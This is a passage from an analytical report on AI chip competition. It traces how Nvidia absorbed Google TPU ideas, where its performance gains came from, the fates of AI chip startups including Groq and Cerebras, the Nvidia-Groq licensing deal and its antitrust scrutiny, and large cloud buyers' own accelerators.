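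Nvidia then added matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in the V100, which it announced on 10 May 2017 (Nvidia, 2017). A Tensor Core multiplies two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit floating-point numbers and adds a third matrix in one instruction. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, for a total of 128 operations. The chip performs 81,920 operations a cycle at 1,455 MHz, or 119 trillion a second, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100*.

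A GPU that multiplies 4×4 matrices has to read its memory more often than the TPU did, because each input serves only 4 products instead of 256. But the TPU wasted part of its 256×256 array whenever a matrix was not a multiple of 256 across. A 600×600 matrix from one of Google's LSTMs needed nine passes, which filled 61% of the array on average, but the same matrix divides evenly into 4×4 blocks.

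The Tensor Cores were also small enough to fit inside the GPU's existing cores. The V100 still ran old CUDA programs, and a new version of CUDA let programmers call the Tensor Cores directly. Intel had likewise kept customers' software working when it changed how the Pentium Pro carried out instructions. In *The Era of AI Computing*, a post on FedScoop, Huang promised that Nvidia would tune every major AI programming framework for the V100, including Google's TensorFlow. Nvidia could also spread the V100's research and development cost over many buyers. Huang put that cost at $3 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia's Latest GPU Chips Advance AI*.

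The clearest case of copying is a number format. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The usual 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 bits of exponent and 10 of mantissa, so it can't represent anything above 65,504, and very small numbers, which are common in training, round to zero. Google's software had been saving space by dropping the last 16 bits of 32-bit numbers, which leaves 8 bits of exponent and 7 of mantissa. This format, bfloat16, has about the same range as a 32-bit number but far fewer digits.

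Google built bfloat16 into its second chip, TPUv2, which could train networks as well as run them. The chip multiplied bfloat16 inputs, kept every bit of each product, and did the additions in 32 bits, so the results matched those of Google's existing software on CPUs and GPUs. A bfloat16 multiplier is also about half the size of an FP16 one, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits it handles, and bfloat16 has 8 where FP16 has 11 (counting the implied bit in each).

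Nvidia adopted bfloat16 in the A100 in May 2020, three years after Google announced TPUv2. It also added its own format, TF32, which combines bfloat16's exponent size with FP16's mantissa size. Besides improving efficiency, bfloat16 support let models trained in that format on TPUs run on Nvidia's chips in the same format.

Nvidia seems to have reached the next step before Google. Its H100, announced on 22 March 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts next-generation H100 GPUs, its most powerful chips yet*, 2022), has what Nvidia calls a Transformer Engine. In each layer of a network, the chip and its software choose between 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and rescale the values to fit. Google researchers had invented the transformer in 2017, but no earlier TPU is known to have had such a feature.

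| Feature | Google's first use | Nvidia's first use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit whole-number arithmetic for inference | 2015, first TPU | September 2016, P4 and P40 | 1 to 2 years |
| Matrix units | 2015, first TPU | May 2017, V100 | about 2 years |
| bfloat16 in hardware | May 2017, TPUv2 | May 2020, A100 | 3 years |
| 8-bit floating point chosen layer by layer | None known before Nvidia's | March 2022, H100 | None |

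The table gives Nvidia's announcement dates, and customers received the chips some months later. It also can't show who learned from whom. Google published the TPU's internal design one month before Nvidia announced the V100, far too late to influence that chip. Nvidia worked closely with Google on TensorFlow and may have known more than the public did, but it also had its own researchers working on the same questions. Nvidia could respond quickly because it already understood the problem, so Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity probably describes the case better than imitation does.

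### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally's 2023 talk charted the peak number of 8-bit operations per second for a single Nvidia chip. The peak rose from 3.94 trillion for the K20X, a Kepler chip, to 4,000 trillion for the H100, a thousandfold gain in ten years. He divided the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000. The factors are easier to compare when counted in doublings.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
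|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions, such as those for Tensor Cores | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |

The factor of 16 for number formats comes from the size of the multipliers. A multiplier that handles a quarter as many digits is about a sixteenth of the size, so about 16 times as many fit in the same space.

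Complex instructions save energy. Dally estimated that fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. A 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that issues one instruction per multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules for each. A matrix instruction takes 110 picojoules, or 140 with the overhead. If it does the 64 multiply-adds of a 4×4 product, each uses 2.2 picojoules, about a fourteenth as much, which is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

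Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. From the A100 on, Nvidia's Tensor Cores can skip two of every four weights if the model's developers have set those two to zero. Google had no time to add sparsity support to the first TPU.

Ideas that anyone can copy account for more than eight of the ten doublings. No company owns 8-bit arithmetic, and Google had shown that a new team could build a matrix unit in 15 months. The manufacturing gain was not exclusive to Nvidia either, because TSMC also sells its processes to Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia and its rivals could therefore adopt each other's hardware ideas within one or two generations. On this evidence, a lead in hardware design lasts roughly until the next chip arrives. Anything that protected Nvidia for longer was most likely its software.

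Using fewer bits is the largest factor and the hardest to repeat. A designer can go from 32 bits to 8 only once, and going from 8 to 4 gives at most another fourfold gain. Nvidia has since moved to 4 bits. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the gain at 5,000 times over 12 years, a figure that includes the 4-bit format and packages that hold several chips.

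These are an Nvidia executive's figures for peak speed, and actual programs gain less. Dally's chart shows the A100 as ten times as fast as the V100. In the 2020 training tests of MLPerf, a set of standard AI tests that companies run under common rules, the A100 was up to about twice as fast, DV Hardware reported. The tenfold figure is the product of a 2.5-fold gain in 16-bit arithmetic, a doubling from 8-bit numbers and a doubling from sparsity. Training at the time normally used neither 8-bit numbers nor sparsity, so only the 2.5-fold gain applied.

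Better software made the V100 system up to twice as fast on the same tests in less than two years, about as large a gain as a new generation of chips brought. Inference gains come closer to Dally's figures. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, and Nvidia's *H100 Transformer Engine Supercharges AI Training* reports MLPerf inference results up to 4.3 times as fast on BERT, a language model. Nvidia ran those tests itself and chose the best result to publicise, but the published rules limit how much it could overstate its chips' speed.

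### Why the TPU survived

In 2017 it was reasonable to expect Google to give up on the TPU. The Next Platform wondered whether a custom chip made sense when Nvidia was releasing a better GPU almost every year, and suggested that Google might as well buy GPUs if it couldn't keep up. Buck said that the same performance should cost far less on a GPU. Huang offered other companies a free design for an inference chip that Nvidia had developed for cars, and wrote that "No one else needs to invest in building an inferencing TPU."

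Google went on to build TPUs for training as well as inference. CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google's AI chip* reports that Huang played down the first TPU at a 2016 trade show, saying that training was the harder problem and that GPUs were much better at it. That was true of the first TPU, but Google had decided to build a training chip in late 2014, before the first TPU was in use. It announced TPUv2 a week after the V100 and linked up to 256 of the chips directly so that they could work on one model. According to Jouppi, the full systems in each of the next two generations were about ten times as powerful as those in the generation before.

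Google could do this because it was its own customer. It knew in 2013 how much speech recognition it would need to run, and it did not have to persuade anyone to buy the chip. It also did not need Nvidia's libraries, because its developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, which Google had created, and Google supplied the software that translated those programs for the TPU. The six networks in the 2017 study took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code each. Google paid only to design and make its chips, while a buyer of GPUs also paid Nvidia's profit margin. A TPU could therefore be somewhat worse than the latest GPU and still save Google money.

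At the end of 2025 Google owned more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, a lead that the research group Epoch AI attributes to TPUs. Epoch's estimates convert every chip into H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed, so they are approximate for the same reason as Dally's chart.

Nvidia kept its lead in the chips that companies buy, so this is a case of absorption, mostly by copying. It fits the strong form of the claim for ideas, since every important feature of the first TPU had a counterpart in Nvidia's GPUs within about two years. But copying those features did not win back the computing that Google had moved to its own chips, and Google later began offering TPUs to other companies. A startup selling the same chip in 2015 would have been in a much weaker position than Google, with a year or two to find customers and help them move their software before Nvidia offered something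 similar that ran their existing programs.

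## AI chip startups: closed, bought or independent, 2016 to 2026

Jonathan Ross, one of the engineers who started the TPU at Google, left in 2016 to found Groq. Dozens of other people started AI chip companies around the same time. Unlike Google, all of these companies had to find outside buyers for their chips.

### How many dropped out

Nobody keeps a complete list of these companies. The closest is a survey of commercial AI accelerators that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has published most years since 2019. The 2025 edition, *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), listed chips from 49 companies, counting Habana as part of Intel. About 16 were large established firms such as Google, Huawei and Texas Instruments, and about 33 were startups or young specialists. The survey team had removed five young companies since 2023. Untether AI and Esperanto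 were winding down, and AlphaICs seemed to have gone out of business. Cornami had switched to chips that compute on encrypted data, and AImotive was selling designs instead of chips.

Three of the 38 young companies, about 8%, closed in two years. That figure may understate the failure rate, because the survey includes startups only after they announce a chip's speed and power use, so it misses any that ran out of money earlier. The survey also tracks products rather than owners, so it still listed Graphcore a year after SoftBank bought the company. Many of the 33 don't compete with Nvidia's main business. Hailo and Syntiant make small chips for devices such as cameras and microphones. Biren, Cambricon and Moore Threads sell mostly in China, where American export controls keep out Nvidia's best products.

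The record looks worse among startups that aimed at data centres. These are seven of the best-known that closed or were sold. The amounts raised are approximate and come from company announcements and press reports.

| Startup | Raised | What happened | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | $25 million | Intel bought it in 2016 | $350 to $408 million |
| Habana Labs | $120 million | Intel bought it in 2019 | $2 billion |
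| Wave Computing | $200 million | Went bankrupt in 2020 | None |
| Graphcore | $700 million | SoftBank bought it in 2024 | Reportedly about $600 million |
| Untether AI | $150 million | Closed in 2025; AMD hired its staff | Not disclosed |
| Esperanto | $125 million | Closed in 2025 | None |
| Groq | $1.7 billion | Nvidia licensed its design and hired its team in 2025 | $17 billion |

Graphcore, a British company, was once the best funded of Nvidia's European challengers, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Its second chip had 1,472 small cores and 900 megabytes of memory on the chip itself. That was enough for the image networks of the late 2010s, but language models soon needed hundreds of times as much, and the chip had to fetch the rest from slower external memory. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $205 million. SoftBank later bought the company, probably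 for less than investors had put in.

Of the seven, only Groq went to Nvidia, the market leader. Intel, AMD and SoftBank, which all wanted a way into Nvidia's market, took four of the others. Intel also negotiated in late 2025 to buy SambaNova, reportedly for $1.6 billion, about a third of its 2021 valuation, but no deal followed. Nvidia outpaced most of these startups and did not need to buy them. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and famous failures are easier to find than obscure ones, but the pattern suggests that a leader buys a challenger only when the challenger's chips can do something the leader's cannot.

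### What Groq's chip did differently

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must read the model's weights from memory. Memory speed therefore limits how fast any one user gets an answer. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Groq's chip keeps them on the chip itself in SRAM, the kind of memory other processors use for caches. SRAM is much faster, but each byte takes up far more silicon.

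If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token, the speed of memory limits how fast it can run. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its HBM, so one pass takes 21 milliseconds and a user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The current Groq chip reads 150 trillion bytes a second, according to Nvidia. Each chip holds only 500 megabytes, so the model needs 140. If they work in turn, each on its own share of the weights, a pass takes 0.47 milliseconds and the limit is about 2,100 tokens a second. Real systems fall short of both limits because they also spend time on arithmetic and sending data between chips.

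The GPU makes up for this by serving many people at once. One pass over the weights can produce the next token for 64 users as easily as for one, which raises the H100's limit to about 3,000 tokens a second in total, from one chip instead of 140. Groq's chips have little memory left for the data of 64 conversations. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) conclude in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report on the company's March conference, that Groq's chips alone are too expensive for serving tokens in bulk, but that customers will pay a large premium for fast tokens.

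The largest models need many Groq chips because each chip holds only 0.5 gigabytes. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs eight racks, or 2,048 chips, with only 24 gigabytes to spare. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, could hold 20 copies of the same model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the number of Groq racks to four. Groq's third chip has no hardware for such a format, but Nvidia plans to add it in a revised version.

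The other unusual feature is that the compiler schedules all of the chip's work before the program starts. On a GPU, the hardware schedules groups of threads as the program runs, and a read takes longer when the data are not in a cache. Groq left out the caches, so every read takes a known number of clock cycles. If a read takes five cycles, for example, the compiler can start it five cycles before the multipliers need the weights, so they never wait. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* explains that the compiler plans the whole machine this way, not one chip at a time.

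Patel and colleagues describe the layout as strips of circuits, each with a single job, such as storing data, multiplying matrices or rearranging numbers. Data flow across the strips while instructions flow along them, similar to the systolic array in the TPU. The timetable suits neural networks because their arithmetic is the same for every input. It works much less well for programs that branch unpredictably, and Groq's compiler has to work out a new timetable for each new model.

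Groq's engineering was ahead of its manufacturing. It described its first chip, which had 230 megabytes of SRAM, in 2020 and made it on a 14-nanometre process when competitors were using 7-nanometre ones. The second chip, designed for Samsung's factory in Texas, never reached customers because the links between chips could not run at the speed Groq had advertised, so in late 2025 Groq was still selling a five-year-old design. Reuther and colleagues nevertheless counted Groq, with AMD and Cerebras, among Nvidia's significant competitors, and noted that its chip often beat others made on newer processes. Investors valued the company at $6.9 billion in September 2025.

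### Nvidia adds Groq's chip to its own

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced that Nvidia would license Groq's inference technology and hire Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff. News reports put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). That is still about two and a half times Groq's valuation three months earlier, but less than four weeks of Nvidia's profit at its autumn 2026 rate.

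Nvidia showed the Groq 3 LPX rack on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. It could move so quickly because Groq had already designed the chip. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia had no part in the design. Groq had apparently fixed the faulty links of its second-generation chip in this third generation, which Samsung makes on a 4-nanometre process. The rack also changed little. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes trays of eight chips, close to the server Groq had designed before the deal, though Patel and colleagues had expected Nvidia to switch to trays of sixteen.

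This makes the case a clear example of Nvidia buying technology rather than developing it. Nvidia's own engineering will appear only in later chips, such as one due alongside its Feynman GPUs. TSMC will make that chip, which will use Nvidia's own links between chips.

Nvidia sells the Groq rack as an addition to its GPUs. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that Buck, Nvidia's head of large-scale computing, called it a coprocessor that helps with every layer of the model on every token. The split of work between the chips follows from the structure of a transformer. Each layer has an attention step, in which the current token draws on everything earlier in the conversation, and a feed-forward step, which applies fixed weights to that token alone. Only the attention step needs a stored record of the conversation, the KV cache, which grows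 with every token and differs for every user.

The GPUs read the prompt and do the attention because they have the memory for many users' caches and can handle work that changes size as it runs. The Groq chips do the feed-forward step, whose timing a compiler can plan in advance. Moving that step off the GPUs also frees memory for more users. Many large models send each token to only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, called experts, so serving more users keeps more of the experts busy.

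This arrangement requires constant traffic between the two kinds of chip. In a model with 60 layers, each token crosses from GPU to Groq chip and back 60 times. Techzine gives Nvidia's target as up to 1,500 tokens a second. At that maximum, each token has 667 microseconds, which leaves under 6 microseconds for each of the 120 crossings, including the time for arithmetic. Patel and colleagues warn that this traffic can become the bottleneck. Groq's chips also cannot communicate directly with Nvidia's GPUs, so FPGAs in each tray translate between them.

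Customers can avoid most of the traffic by having the GPUs process the prompt and send the cache once, then having the Groq chips generate the whole answer. They can also use the Groq chips to run a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens, which the main model checks in one step. According to Patel and colleagues, this usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens to each step.

In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the rack was in full production and that Nebius, a cloud company, would be the first to offer it. Nvidia also published a speed test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. On Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the system generated 3,400 tokens a second after a prompt of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which Nvidia did not name. The long prompt makes the result more impressive because it requires a large cache. But the model's 31 billion parameters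 would fit in 62 Groq chips at one byte each, a quarter of one rack, so the test is a poor guide to models that need eight racks. The test also did not measure cost, which had been a weakness of Groq's chips.

Groq's chip also helped Nvidia get around supply shortages, a benefit few people mentioned in December. Nvidia's newest GPUs need TSMC's 3-nanometre process and HBM, both scarce in 2026. Groq's chip is made in Samsung's factories and uses no HBM, so every Groq rack adds to what Nvidia can sell without taking parts away from a GPU. Nvidia hardly risked cannibalising its own sales, the concern that held Intel back from 64-bit x86.

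### A licence in place of a merger

American companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before a large merger, and the agencies can go to court to stop it. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020, but the FTC sued in December 2021 and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

Nvidia bought no shares in Groq. Peddie's *Nvidia makes a dramatic, gigantic acquisition-licensing deal with Groq* reports that Groq remains independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and still runs its cloud service. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may sell the same rights to others. Microsoft made a similar deal in 2024, when it hired most of the AI company Inflection's staff and paid a licence fee that Inflection passed on to investors. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) quotes the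 Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who wrote that the licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive". Patel and colleagues think that regulators would probably have blocked an ordinary purchase of Groq.

In March 2026 two Democratic senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to Huang that Nvidia had acquired Groq in all but name. They argued that a licence is worth much less to anyone else once the people who develop the technology work for Nvidia. They also pointed out that Nvidia had done the same thing with Enfabrica, a startup that makes chips for connecting accelerators, for more than $900 million three months before the Groq deal. They cited a Reuters report that the Groq deal ended OpenAI's talks to buy chips from Groq. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

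Their legal argument rests on a federal merger notification rule, which requires the agencies to ignore any device companies use to avoid notifying them and to look at the substance of the transaction. The argument is hard to make because, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, merger law applies mainly when a company comes under a new owner's control, and Nvidia's licence gave it no control over Groq. Enforcers would have to show that two ordinary business decisions, a licence and a round of hiring, together worked as a merger.

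Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the $17 billion as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as technology. Goodwill is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify, and American accounting rules allow it only when a company acquires a business. The rules also don't let a buyer list the people it hires as an asset, so their value is included in goodwill. It is hard to read these figures as the price of a patent licence, but they don't settle the question in court, because competition law defines an acquisition differently.

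In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger under British law, but cleared it because it did little harm to competition.

The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the Groq announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, according to the same report. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal a prime example of the American system "working as designed". Stanciuc objects that this defends the result without addressing whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid review.

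How much competition the deal removed depends on what Groq would have become. Groq had failed to ship its second chip, and its product was too expensive for bulk work. But it had a working third chip, plenty of new money and possibly OpenAI as a customer, and a customer of that size could have paid for several more generations. Other companies' willingness to take out a licence would be good evidence for Nvidia's side. The existence of a healthy rival selling the same kind of speed is also good evidence for it.

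### Cerebras

Cerebras, which Andrew Feldman and four colleagues started in California in 2015, makes the largest chips in the world. A factory normally prints dozens of identical chips on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer as one chip. The current version measures 46,225 square millimetres, compared with 814 for Nvidia's H100.

Others had tried to build wafer-sized chips since the 1960s and failed because of defects. If a process leaves one defect in every 10 square centimetres, a chip the size of an H100 has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of the chips have none. A wafer-sized chip has about 46 and almost no chance of having none. Cerebras divided the wafer into hundreds of thousands of tiny identical cores, added spares, and routed data around the faulty ones. Each defect then disables about one core in 900,000.

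A wafer-sized chip holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, the same as 88 of the chips in Nvidia's Groq racks. Like Groq's design, it has very fast access to weights, but it needs far fewer slow links between chips. It also shares Groq's limited memory capacity, and a trillion one-byte parameters would need 23 wafers. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking as manufacturing processes improve, so the third version of the chip, on a newer process, holds only 10% more than the second.

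Cerebras depended for years on one buyer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, which accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. Demand for fast answers then changed its business, especially demand from programmers who wait while an AI agent works through hundreds of steps. In January 2026 OpenAI signed a contract with Cerebras worth more than $10 billion. StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026) reports that by the summer Cerebras had 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity under contract and was a launch partner for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cerebras (2026) also lists the security firm CrowdStrike, which uses Cerebras to check network traffic with language models in real time.

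Most of these customers send prompts to Cerebras's cloud service and get text back, so they have no kernels to rewrite. Cerebras's engineers adapt each model to the wafer once for all customers. This gets around the software that protects Nvidia, at least for inference, but Cerebras has to pay for the data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% from a year earlier to $142 million, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

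Cerebras is growing quickly, but from a tiny base. Its gross margin comes from Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), and the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's results.

| Latest quarter | Cerebras (to September 2026) | Nvidia (to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.21 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $0.21 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Growth in data-centre revenue over a year | 55% | 110% |
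| Gross margin | 20% | 74.8% |
| Result | Loss of 67 cents a share | Profit of $2.70 a share |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was about 510 times Cerebras's total revenue, up from about 380 times a year earlier, because Nvidia's business grew faster. Cerebras grew 70% by its preferred measure, which leaves out some accounting items, and it expects revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter. That growth would leave Nvidia's market share unchanged to one decimal place.

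The margins matter more for the future. Nvidia could cut its prices by about two-thirds before its margin fell to Cerebras's 20%. Cerebras also gives its largest customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price, and deducts their value from revenue, as Intel did with its payments to tablet makers. The deduction came to $36 million in the quarter, about 15% of revenue before the deduction. Cerebras had expected a higher margin, and it should improve as new data centres fill up, but for now the company's prices don't cover its costs.

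Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that Cerebras has orders worth $26 billion, much of that from OpenAI. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about four times as much every three months. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have also signed up, but total orders rose by only $1 billion in the quarter, which suggests that the new contracts are small. Feldman told analysts that long waits and higher prices for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras. If so, some of the demand for its chips may disappear when the GPU shortage ends.

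The Groq deal gave Nvidia one SRAM design and may have helped Cerebras, which has another, because Nvidia's competitors now need a fast chip to put beside their own. AMD has announced a joint inference system with Cerebras, and Amazon is pairing Cerebras's wafers with its own Trainium chips. Both systems, like Nvidia's, use one chip to read the prompt and another to write the answer. Cerebras began selling its first wafer-sized system in 2019, and seven years later it is still independent but does not threaten Nvidia's lead.

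### Chips for one kind of model

Groq and Cerebras can run many kinds of neural network. Some newer startups give up part of that range for more speed. Reuther and colleagues rank types of accelerator by how long it takes to change the program. A GPU takes seconds or minutes, a chip like Groq's takes minutes, and one like Cerebras's takes minutes or hours. An ASIC with the calculation fixed in its circuits takes months, because changing it requires a new chip. They found few ASICs on the market, since most buyers want the same hardware to run many models. Etched, MatX and Taalas are betting that this will change.

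| Startup | What the design assumes | What it gives up | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatX | Customers run very large language models | Good performance on small models and other networks | Raised $500 million in February 2026; first deliveries planned for 2027 |
| Etched | Customers run transformers | Every other type of network | Announced complete systems in June 2026 |
| Taalas | Customers run one particular model | Every other model | Showed its first chip in February 2026 |

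MatX, which two former Google engineers founded in 2022, gives up the least. Its planned chip uses a large systolic array that software can divide into smaller ones, which avoids much of the waste that Google's first TPU had on awkwardly sized matrices. The chip keeps weights in SRAM and users' caches in HBM. Nvidia gets the same division by joining two kinds of chip, but data then has to move between them. MatX's chip has not been released yet, and by 2027 Nvidia will have had more than a year of Groq sales.

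Etched's chip leaves out the circuits that let a GPU run anything other than a transformer and uses the space for more multipliers. This is a safer bet than it looks, because transformers have been the standard design since soon after 2017. But the chip can become outdated even if transformers remain in use, because designers keep changing what goes on inside them. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, shift the burden from arithmetic to moving data, and extra multipliers don't help with that.

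Taalas goes furthest, with a first chip that has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, built permanently into its wiring, so it hardly needs to read them from memory. The company reported about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, five times the speed in Nvidia's Groq test, though on a model about a quarter of the size. To fit the weights, Taalas rounded most of them to very few bits, and it admitted that this made the answers worse than the original model's.

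Taalas's chips also hold more parameters than Groq's. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips instead of 2,000. Taalas says it can put a new model into silicon in about two months because only two layers of the chip's wiring have to change.

Taalas's chip is useful only while its model is in demand. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas showed the chip. Suppose a model stays in demand for a year after its release and the chip arrives two months in. The chip then has ten months to pay for itself, while a data centre may use a GPU for five years, six times as long. The chip would have to be several times cheaper per token than a GPU to break even, and given the speed Taalas reported, it may well be. The natural buyer is the company that owns the model, because only that company knows when it will replace the model.

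## Large buyers' own chips and Nvidia's share of the market, 2015 to 2026

The startups had to find buyers, but Nvidia's largest customers can design chips for their own use. Google has done so since 2015. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have followed, and OpenAI has commissioned its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

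### Why customers make strong challengers

A customer that makes its own chips avoids Nvidia's profit margin. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8%, so its customers paid about $4 for every dollar it spent making what they bought. Google pays a smaller margin to Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's TPU designs into finished layouts and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin at around 60%, or $2.50 for every dollar of manufacturing cost. Amazon has its own chip designers, from Annapurna Labs, which it bought in 2015, and pays outside design firms less.

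Epoch estimates that Google paid about $12,000 for each Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, while Nvidia took in $33,000 to $42,000 for each Blackwell GPU it sold in a rack system. Other estimates of the TPU's price run from $8,000 to $13,000. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic of 4,614 trillion operations a second for Ironwood and about 5,000 trillion for Blackwell. Google therefore pays about $13,000 for the same peak speed that costs Nvidia's customers at least $33,000. SemiAnalysis estimates that transformers reach about 90% of the TPU's peak speed, compared with 70 to 80% of a GPU's, so an Ironwood may also do slightly more useful work than a Blackwell.

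Google also has to pay for the design. If a chip programme costs $1 billion and saves $20,000 per chip, it breaks even at 50,000 chips. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, enough to recover that cost 28 times at the same saving per chip. A company that needs 5,000 accelerators would save $100 million on chips but lose $900 million overall, which is why only the largest buyers design their own.

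All these buyers share the other advantages Google had with its first TPU. They write their own kernels, often for a few models they designed themselves, know roughly what they will be running in two years, and need no sales force.

Large buyers can also survive a bad chip, because they keep buying GPUs in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's first accelerator, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale. Its designers had apparently aimed it more at image processing than at language models. A startup would probably have closed after that, but Microsoft built a second chip. Tesla gave up on its training chip, Dojo, disbanding the team in August 2025 after years of work, and it still trains its models on Nvidia hardware.

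### Google becomes a seller

For years Google only rented out TPUs through its cloud service. In the second quarter of 2026 it began delivering them to customers' own data centres (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in July that it had booked a little revenue from these orders and expected more in 2027. By October TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business, which took in $30.7 billion in the quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Oracle and Crux AI will also offer TPUs to their customers.

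On 9 November 2026 Google announced its third and fourth new TPU systems of the year. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Two weeks earlier the head of Google's cloud business had cited more than 100 "significant" customers, so the company does not seem to have a fixed definition of a TPU customer.

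In April, Huang claimed that Anthropic accounted for all the growth of TPUs and Trainium. The claim had some basis, since Anthropic has committed to as many as a million TPUs and no other published outside order is as large. But a customer list of 100 makes the claim harder to defend now than in the spring.

Google sells TPUs as part of a complete system that includes compilers, storage and optical networking, complementary assets that most chip startups lack. It is also trying to make TPUs easier to adopt with TorchTPU, software that lets them run programs written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework.

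Google's own needs limit how many TPUs it can sell. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the first priority was the computing Google needs to develop its own models. Google keeps most of its TPUs to use or rent out. Many of the most likely buyers are AI companies that compete with Google's models, so they would depend on a rival for chips. Google also still buys Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's. TPUs supply almost 4 million of Google's total, and Nvidia chips supply most of the rest.

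### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon's Trainium is the second-largest programme. A Trainium2 chip has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, costs Amazon about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100. About 500,000 of them were running for Anthropic at a site in Indiana by October 2025, and Epoch cites SemiAnalysis's report that Anthropic was the only large outside user. That made Huang's remark fairer for Trainium than for TPUs. Since then OpenAI has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. (Companies often measure data centres by the electricity they draw.)

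Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, will work with NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting chips, so that customers can combine the two companies' accelerators in one cluster. Nvidia can therefore earn some revenue from Amazon's chip.

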